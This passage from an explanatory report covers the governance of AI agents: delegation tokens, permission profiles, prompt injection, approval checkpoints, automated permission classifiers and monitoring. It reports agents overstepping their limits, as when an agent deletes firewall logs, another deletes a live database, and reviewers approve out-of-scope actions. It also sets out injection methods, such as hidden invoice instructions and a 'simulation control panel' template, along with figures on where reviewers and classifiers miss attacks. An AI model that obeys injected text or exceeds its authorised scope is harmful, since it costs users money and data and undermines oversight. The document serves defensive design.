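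South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing a password. Their scheme uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that carry signatures to prevent forgery:

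- The user's ID token identifies the person. Websites already use these when people log in through another company's account.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do for this person and when the permission ends. The person signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so a thief can't attach it to a different agent.

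The finance manager would log in to an identity provider, a service that verifies people's identities, then register the invoice agent there and sign a delegation token for this month's payments. When the agent contacted the bank, the bank would check all three tokens with the provider before acting.

The tokens show who authorised the agent, but not whether it is doing what that person wanted. An agent that has misunderstood "clear" as "pay" would present valid tokens with each wrong payment. The scheme also works only with services that accept the tokens. South and colleagues describe the design but don't test it in use.

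IMDA recommends that each agent within an organisation have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A central system should issue all agent identities so that the organisation can find and remove those it no longer needs.

### What an authorization profile records

A delegation token shows a service what an agent may do, but the organisation also needs to know who approved those permissions and on what evidence. The World Economic Forum proposes recording this in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one use of an agent, so two departments that use the same software for different jobs need separate profiles. The table applies the profile's seven sections to the invoice agent.

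| Section | What it records | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope | The agent's purpose and boundaries | Pays approved supplier invoices; never handles payroll |
| Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Accounting software, shared inbox and one UK bank account |
| Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint for each serious one | May read delivery notes; pays only after approval; may not change bank details |
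| Controls and enforcement | How software enforces each limit | The bank refuses payments above £5,000 from this agent |
| Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the results required before the agent gets more authority | Results on last year's invoices |
| Monitoring, incidents and change log | Warning signs, past failures and every change | A duplicate payment in March and the new rule that followed |
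| Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent, and when they must review it | Finance manager and risk owner, every six months |

For each consequential action, the third section also records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who approves it and who handles disputed cases. It can cap the agent's own running costs too, since an agent stuck in a loop may call an expensive model thousands of times.

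The fourth section matters most because a profile cannot by itself stop a payment. The World Economic Forum considers that section complete only when technical controls enforce every limit on the agent's authority. If an office writes "may not change bank details" in the profile but gives the agent an administrator's login, the agent can still change them.

### The confused deputy

In the Australian Signals Directorate procurement scenario, the attacker who took over a low-risk tool could change contracts and approve payments because the agent had permission to do both. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them. The organisation had given the agent broad access to avoid delays, and had reviewed that access only when it deployed the agent. Other agents had since come to rely on its output, so the payments went unquestioned.

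An attacker can exploit a confused deputy without breaking into anything. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to every part of a company's computers. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee doesn't.

The remedy is to check the authority of the person behind the request as well as the agent's own. The update agent should delete logs only for someone who could have deleted them directly. This would stop the employee but may not stop the attacker in the procurement scenario. If the compromised tool gives the agent false information during a job that a manager requested, the check will pass because the manager has the required authority.

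### Prompt injection

Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers train them to give more weight to the user's request than to the contents of an email, but their design doesn't guarantee that they will. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice to get an accounts office's agent to pay the attacker's account.

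*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents in this way. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in simulated tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply to the user also gave no sign of it.

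Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. More capable models were not reliably safer. Despite the low success rate per attempt, attackers eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 tasks. One template, in which attackers told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 tasks and against nine models.

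The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn to work. But the most resistant models carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and many of these didn't count as successful attacks because the agent's reply revealed them, even though in a real office the money could already have been lost.

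Results for later models vary widely with the setting and the number of attacks attempted. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

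If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. They needed 200, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. An office can't tell in advance how hard its own agent's tasks are to attack, and an attacker can send 200 emails at almost no cost.

Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to the news site The Decoder, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser. However, by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% if those tests were independent, and attackers will try methods that the tests did not include. All these figures come from tests, so they are little evidence of how often attackers try to hijack agents in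 actual use.

### Limiting dangerous combinations

Since nobody can rule out prompt injection, a safer design limits what a successful attack can achieve. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that are dangerous together:

- the agent processes untrusted input, such as emails from strangers;
- it can access private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

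Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent may do at most two of these three things in a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If an agent could do all three, an attacker could send it an email telling it to collect private messages and forward them. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does.

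The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the company's accounts and makes payments. The office could split the work between two agents. The first reads the emails and delivery notes and fills in a form with the invoice number, the amount and any dispute, but has no access to the bank. The second sees only the form and makes the payments, so a hidden instruction in an email never reaches it.

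The split keeps the attacker's instructions out of the second agent's input, unless the form has a free-text box, which can carry them. Even without one, the contents of the form may be false. If the form included a bank account number, an attacker could put a false one in the email and the first agent would copy it. The second agent must therefore take the account from the supplier's existing record and the amount from the purchase order.

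Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any attack it picked up from the web would then have no way to send the private information out.

Satisfying the rule doesn't make an agent safe in other ways. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions and code but can change a live database has just two of the properties, yet it could still delete the database by mistake, as Replit's agent did without any attacker. Meta therefore presents the rule as an addition to least privilege.

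### Limits in software and limits in words

Withholding the email tool from an agent stops it from sending emails more reliably than telling it not to in its prompt. *Herding CATs* (Agostino and D'Souza, 2026) applies this principle in a system where a short text file lists the tools each agent may use, and a user changes the agent's permissions by editing the file. The experiments measured how well agents completed tasks, not how well the system resists attack, but the principle is sound when each tool does one narrow thing.

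A list of permitted tools is a much weaker limit when one of the tools is general. An agent with access to a command line can often use it to send an email, delete a file or contact a website, even if none of those actions is on the list. An office that removes the email tool but leaves the command line would also have to block outgoing connections from the agent's computer to stop it from sending email.

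Software limits suit things that an organisation can list, such as files, accounts and amounts. South and colleagues point out that these limits suit open-ended tasks less well, and that the rules can become long and need rewriting for each new system. For example, a list of permitted files cannot express "don't share anything that would embarrass a client". For such judgments, the only option may be a written instruction or a second model that checks the agent's output. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where limits are unreliable.

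South and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. A user describes the limits in ordinary language, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the user corrects the rules before software enforces them. If the finance manager wrote "pay our regular suppliers", the model might list 140 supplier accounts with a maximum for each. She could then remove the builder whose contract ended in June. The weak point is her review, because the software will keep enforcing any mistake she misses. South and colleagues leave open how accurately models translate instructions into rules.

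### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Limits on individual actions can fail when an agent combines several actions. If the office caps each payment at £5,000, an agent could settle a £20,000 invoice in four payments. An agent allowed to read payroll records and email suppliers could read the records for a legitimate reason and later include salaries in an email to a supplier. Kaptein and colleagues argue that ordinary access control can't prevent such sequences, because it is based only on who requests an action and what kind of action it is.

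Their alternative is a policy over the whole path, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the task. Before each step, policy software considers four things: the agent's identity (*A*), the path so far (*P*), the proposed step (*s*) and a shared record of what other agents have done (*Σ*). Each policy *π* turns these into a score from 0 to 1, which represents the probability that the step would break it:

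*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → [0, 1]

Most useful policies give only 0 or 1. For the invoice agent, they might include:

- refuse a payment if it would take the total for that supplier above £5,000 this week;
- refuse a payment to any account whose details changed during this task;
- refuse an external email after the agent has opened payroll records, unless a person has approved it.

The software can keep a few running values, such as the total paid to each supplier and the most sensitive data the agent has opened, and update them after every step, so it doesn't need to reread the whole history each time.

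The shared record is necessary because a harmful sequence of actions may involve several agents. If two agents each pay £4,000 towards the same £8,000 invoice, neither has exceeded the weekly limit on its own. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential knowledge of deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal delegates work to a trading agent, it could pass on confidential information even though each agent used only its own permissions.

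Some policies give scores in between. One that guards against leaks divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has seen by the highest level on the scale. If payroll data has level 4 out of 5, a later external email scores 0.8. The scores from all the policies combine into

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…

so if a second policy gives the same email a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The organisation decides at what score to block a step or ask a person.

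These numbers look more precise than they are. A sensitivity level of 4 out of 5 is no evidence that 80% of such emails would leak anything. The formula also treats violations of different policies as independent, so it counts one danger twice when two policies are triggered by the same payroll file. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the scores is an open problem, and their framework is conceptual, without experiments. An office can get most of the benefit from simple yes-or-no rules, which are also easier to audit.

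Path policies can forbid only the harmful sequences that somebody has already thought of, and an agent may find a new one. The policies also work only if every action passes through the policy software. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the bank directly, so the bank's own limits are still necessary.

### What tight permissions cost

Every limit also blocks some useful work. The payroll rule above would stop an agent that had opened a salary record from emailing a supplier about a late delivery an hour later. Refusing every request would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues aim to get the most useful work done while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. Meta likewise expects its rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions, but doesn't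 measure how much the rule reduces usefulness.

Companies differ in how much usefulness they give up to reduce risk. Stability Solutions, a data-integrity company that IMDA studied, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams, for instance by warning engineers that an upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. Its agent for answering questions from the public has access only to selected data, and employees vet each message before the agent sees it. This vetting keeps most attacks out, but the agent can work only as fast as employees read the messages. The drug company MSD restricts the agents in software it buys to that software by default, which prevents untested interactions but also rules out automating work that spans two products.

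The administrative load grows with the number of agents and tools. An office with 20 agents that use 15 tools each has 300 permissions to justify. If reviewing one takes five minutes, a quarterly review takes 25 hours, not counting time spent investigating refusals or updating rules. Someone will probably grant broad access to save time, as the organisation in the procurement scenario did. The World Economic Forum suggests matching the detail of a profile to the risk, and recording an agent's expected benefit in advance so that the organisation can compare it with the cost of governing the agent.

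Narrower access can also make an agent work better, because it leaves fewer irrelevant tools to choose by mistake. Agostino and D'Souza cite experiments in which the share of correct tool calls fell from about 95% to 25% as the number of available tools rose from one to eight. A drop that steep can't be typical, since many agents handle far more than eight tools.

Identity standards are the least mature part of the system. IMDA notes that current systems usually give fixed permissions to one identifiable individual. An agent may need permissions that change from task to task, serve several users with different rights, or create other agents to act for it. Developers are extending existing standards such as OAuth, but an office can't assume that its bank or suppliers will recognise an agent's credentials.

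The difficulty increases when agents from different organisations deal with each other. A buyer's agent might be authorised to agree a price of up to £10,000, while the seller's agent needs a manager's approval for any discount, and each may be unable to verify the other's limits. The World Economic Forum offers no general way to resolve such conflicts. Until services can check each other's delegations, it is safer to keep an agent inside one organisation's systems, where a single administrator can see and revoke its permissions, and to have people make any commitments to outsiders.

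## Human approval while the agent works

When the invoice agent proposes a payment, the office's policy software can allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person. The agent can't make a held payment until that person approves it. This checkpoint protects the office only if dangerous requests reach the person and the person recognises them as dangerous.

### Where to put checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. Users can also set their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. In the accounts office, the agent could read a delivery note without approval, but it would need approval for a change to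 a supplier's bank details or a bill for three times the supplier's usual amount.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, works similarly. It reads files without needing approval. A user's approval for editing files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can request approval again. Permanent approvals prevent many interruptions, but they rely on a judgment that someone may have made months earlier.

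If nobody is available to review an action, IMDA advises that the system refuse it. This is safe, but an agent that runs overnight may leave 40 requests for the morning, when the quickest way to clear them is to approve them all. The office should therefore schedule work that needs approval for hours when a reviewer is present.

Checkpoints can also save time on long tasks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, participants usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Each check takes the user's time, but the further the agent continues after an unnoticed error, the longer it takes to find the error and redo the work. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimise total expected time.

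In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checking every step was unpopular in the earlier study, where one participant said "I'd rather do it myself". The model applies only if the agent can redo its work, so it can't be used to decide where to stop an agent that makes payments.

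### What a reviewer needs to see

According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a reviewer needs to see the proposed action, the relevant evidence and any unresolved uncertainty, and needs the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. Many approval prompts show only the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

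Even an exact description of the action can be misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an external auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

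Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
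| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last display added no facts, but it connected the relevant events in one statement, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, although the difference from the full log could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the last two displays.

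The statement of consequences has to come from a reliable record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. When a monitor like this misses a violation, the reviewer gets no warning.

IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For the invoice agent, a good request might read:

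> Pay Harris Joinery £3,200 for invoice 1187. The delivery note matches. The supplier's bank details changed on 3 November after an email, and there is no record of a phone call to confirm them. The bank may be unable to recover the payment.

A reviewer who reads this knows to phone Harris before approving. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers also write down their reasons, which makes it harder to approve without thinking.

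### Approving the plan, each action or the finished result

Approving a plan requires only one decision, and people seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Some of that gap must exist because there are more ways to disagree with a plan than with a command to run some tests.

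However, people are not necessarily good at judging plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants used an LLM agent for six everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. Most participants trusted the flawed plans. Depending on the task and group, their trust matched the quality of the plan in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was good, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed.

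Letting participants edit the plans made the good ones slightly worse, lowering one from a quality score of 5 to an average of 4.3 in one group. But it helped with a plan that had combined two actions into one step, which made the agent skip a transaction. No participant completed that task with the original plan, while 10% to 13% did when they could edit it.

Users who approve each action can catch errors that the plan doesn't show. In one task, the plan to choose a travel itinerary was correct, but the agent tended to pick one that didn't match the request. When participants could correct individual steps, the success rate rose from 3–6% to about 22%, so most still got the wrong result.

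Approving only the finished result suits work that stays in draft, such as a memo or a proposed change to code. It doesn't help with a payment that has already gone out, or with an omission that the result doesn't show. In the accounts office, a manager could combine all three kinds of approval by approving the list of invoices before the agent starts, approving any unusual payment individually, and comparing the agent's report with the bank statement at the end.

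### How people supervise agents in practice

The earlier figure that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The figure is based on 60 agents in live or pilot use, 47% of which took fewer than five steps. The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025 and also interviewed 20 teams.

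These short runs were mostly deliberate. Of the 20 teams, 16 used structured workflows in which developers set the sequence of tasks. In one of these workflows, agents suggested repairs to live systems and engineers decided whether to carry them out. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each response. Experts then reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

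Coding agents get much more freedom, especially from experienced users. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Interruptions are therefore weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous action in time. Customers' other agents also had less supervision on harder work, as people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest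 tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Human approval has since become even rarer. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic began replacing users' approvals with auto mode's classifier by default in August, and by November the change covered interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

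The two sets of figures describe different kinds of work. Programmers can quickly check and undo an agent's work. One of the teams Pan and colleagues studied used an agent to prepare requests for insurance approval, where a mistake may only show up later as a lost payment or a delay for a patient. An accounts office has more in common with that team than with programmers.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

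Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. It can affect even the first request a person sees, especially if the system is usually right. Approval fatigue develops as repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention.

Approval rates suggest that both are common, but don't prove it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August figures. But if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include requests they know are bad.

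Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

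Most testers approved the command even early on, when fatigue could not have been the cause. Automation bias may explain this, but so may indifference, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The later fall is consistent with fatigue, although people who had seen 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who had seen few.

People outside the software industry did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the requests, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They were much more likely to let the agent phone the airport to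 confirm a flight (88%) than read private messages (35%). Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want the agent to make the call.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best display refused 76% of harmful requests. The results of the three studies may differ so much because problem requests were more common in some than in others. Half of the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study and 7 in 18 went too far in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a session of ordinary ones. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate this cause. But harmful requests are rare in most offices too, so it is probably too optimistic to expect reviewers there to catch three-quarters of them.

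Fatigue also leads people to switch approval off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had set their agent to act without asking. They accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest requests

Suppose an office's agents make 100 requests a day, of which 2 are harmful. A reviewer who looks at all 100 and catches half of the harmful ones misses one a day.

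Now suppose software selects the riskiest 10 requests for the reviewer and lets the other 90 through. If those 10 contain 90% of the harmful requests, they include 1.8 a day on average. With more time for each, the reviewer catches 80% of them, or 1.44. The reviewer wrongly approves the other 0.36, and nobody reviews another 0.2, so the office misses 0.56 a day.

The advantage depends on how well the software selects requests. If the selected requests contain a share *s* of the harm and the reviewer catches 80% of that share, the office catches 0.8*s* of all harm. This exceeds the 50% caught by reviewing everything only if *s* is above 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Below that, reviewing every request is better. If full review caught only 13.6% of the harm, as in Anthropic's test, *s* would only need to exceed 17%.

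Selective review also blocks fewer legitimate requests. Reviewers using Hossain and colleagues' best display refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a person reviewing all 100 daily requests would wrongly refuse about 14, compared with about one if they reviewed only the riskiest 10.

The weakest assumption is that people catch more when they have less to review. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything. Going from 18 requests to 10 may be too small a change to improve attention. Still, if the office's reviewer still caught only 50%, selective review would miss 1.1 harmful requests a day, more than full review would. The office has to make sure that reviewers use the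 time they save to examine the evidence.

The office can estimate how well the software selects requests for review by having someone carefully check a random five of the 90 it leaves out each day. After 100 days, these 500 requests should include about one harmful request if the software selects 90% of the harmful ones, and about four if it selects 62.5%. This is slow, and the estimate can quickly become outdated, for example when a fraudster learns that the office reviews payments above £2,000 and sends an invoice for £1,900.

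### Passing approval to automated reviewers

Human approval becomes impractical with large numbers of agents. At 33 seconds per decision, one person could review about 870 requests in an eight-hour day without a break. A company with 1,000 agents each making 100 requests a day would need 115 reviewers. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

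Claude Code's auto mode is an example of automated review. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something, and keeps out any instructions an attacker has hidden in a file. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

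The classifier makes a quick first decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. This second stage reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

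In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. A reviewer who isn't paying attention therefore adds almost nothing to a good classifier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and another model graded the sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

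Automated reviewers did much worse in an independent test reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The test used maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as to delete old files, without specifying whose. The reviewer built into Claude Code approved 54% of actions that went beyond the permitted scope, while the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%.

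Nearly all of these actions (132 of 143) broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain user and project. They had the reviewers judge the same actions with and without this sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | With limits stated |
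|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rates for out-of-scope actions are based on only 24 actions, and its reviewer's decisions varied between runs. But the improvement was large for all three products, whereas using a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

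Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged the damage to be small or reversible. Software should therefore refuse actions that lack authority, however small the likely harm.

Yang and colleagues' limits were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Ordinary users may write less useful ones. In a third group in Yan's experiment, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Overall, their blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything individually. A rule such as "ask before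 spending" postpones a decision that a specific limit, such as "pay only suppliers on this list, up to £5,000", would settle in advance.

An automated reviewer can examine a command's effects as well as its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and records its effects. A model then reviews a short report of these effects, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects it.

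With Caper, 6.7% of tasks in one benchmark ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six other systems. In a second benchmark, where researchers had hidden the harm inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't try out a bank transfer.

### Independent judgment and accountability

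Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. For example, a malicious software package could instruct the agent to download files before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the download looks like normal preparation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

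An automated reviewer may also miss the same problems the agent does. In each of the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the same company had developed the agent's model and the reviewer's, and Qwen Code used one model for both. The reviewers often approved the agents' mistakes, but most of those mistakes involved missing information, so the results can't show how much shared training contributed.

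Removing people from approval altogether would lose their knowledge and their accountability. A person may know things that neither model does, for example that a builder's contract ended in June or that nobody has phoned Harris Joinery. A person can also answer for a decision to a supplier, an employer or a court, which software cannot.

A person's name on an approval doesn't guarantee that they examined what they approved. *LAAF* (2026) distinguishes ceremonial review, where someone formally signs off, from substantive review, where they question the evidence and reasoning. According to the paper, reviewers drift into ceremonial review when they have too much to review or the output is fluent enough. A clerk who clicks through 100 payments a day takes the blame for the bad ones without having had a real chance to stop them.

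The evidence favours letting automated reviewers decide on frequent, reversible actions, within limits that a named person has written and can explain. People should keep decisions that are irreversible or depend on knowledge outside the system. Anthropic, which has the strongest commercial reason to recommend auto mode, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the accounts office, the finance manager is therefore responsible for the supplier list, the payment limits, the exceptions she approves and the decision to let software handle the rest.

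### Testing the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These records are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A reviewer who rejects 2% of requests may be catching every harmful one or rejecting harmless ones at random, and a reviewer who takes ten minutes to respond may be investigating carefully or doing something else.

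Very short review times are more informative. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically needed 33 to 39 seconds to judge a request with its evidence, so someone who regularly approves similar requests in three seconds can't be reading them. A reviewer who differs from the others may be the more careful one. If four people approve 99% of requests and a fifth approves 90%, the fifth may be the only one checking bank details.

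The office can measure how often reviewers catch bad requests by planting some among the real ones. It could model these on past incidents, such as a duplicate invoice or a fraudulent change of bank details. The software must intercept the planted requests so that no money moves if a reviewer approves one. They should also be rare, because reviewers who see one every hour will be more alert than they are in normal work.

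Because planted errors are rare, it takes a long time to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. At one planted error a week, 20 errors take nearly five months. Pooling results from five reviewers would shorten this to a month, but could hide one who approves everything. The office can test an automated reviewer with thousands of planted errors in a day, and should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

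A careful reviewer can still have a low catch rate if the requests leave out evidence or if 60 are waiting at once. *LAAF* also notes that oversight depends on an organisation's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. If a manager complains whenever a refused payment makes a supplier wait, reviewers will learn to approve, and more training won't change that.

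## Monitoring, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

Reviewers approve some bad requests, and most of an agent's actions never reach a reviewer. An office that stops watching each step needs other ways to find and repair mistakes: records the agent can't alter, alerts, an external way to stop the agent, a tested recovery plan, and a way for affected people to challenge what the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox": the less people watch an agent, the more useful it becomes, but the more they depend on the software and procedures around it.

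### One wrong payment

Suppose the email that changed Harris Joinery's bank details on 3 November came from a fraudster, and nobody phoned Harris to confirm the change. A week later, the agent proposes to pay £3,200 for invoice 1187. The account matches the one on file, so the request passes every automatic check, and a hurried reviewer approves it. In this example, the bank holds outgoing payments for half an hour before sending them.

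| Time on 10 November | What happens | What the office can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent requests the payment | Refuse it |
| 10:01 | The payment service sends the instruction, and the bank queues it | Cancel the instruction and keep the money |
| 10:30 | The bank sends the £3,200 | Ask the receiving bank to freeze and return it |
| 11:15 | The fraudster moves the money to other accounts | Report the fraud, with little chance of recovery |

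Until 10:30, the office can get the money back on its own. After that it needs another bank's help, and by 11:15 there may be nothing left to return. If the bank sent payments within seconds, the office would have almost no time to cancel. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checkpoint placed after a payment only records consent, and does so too late.

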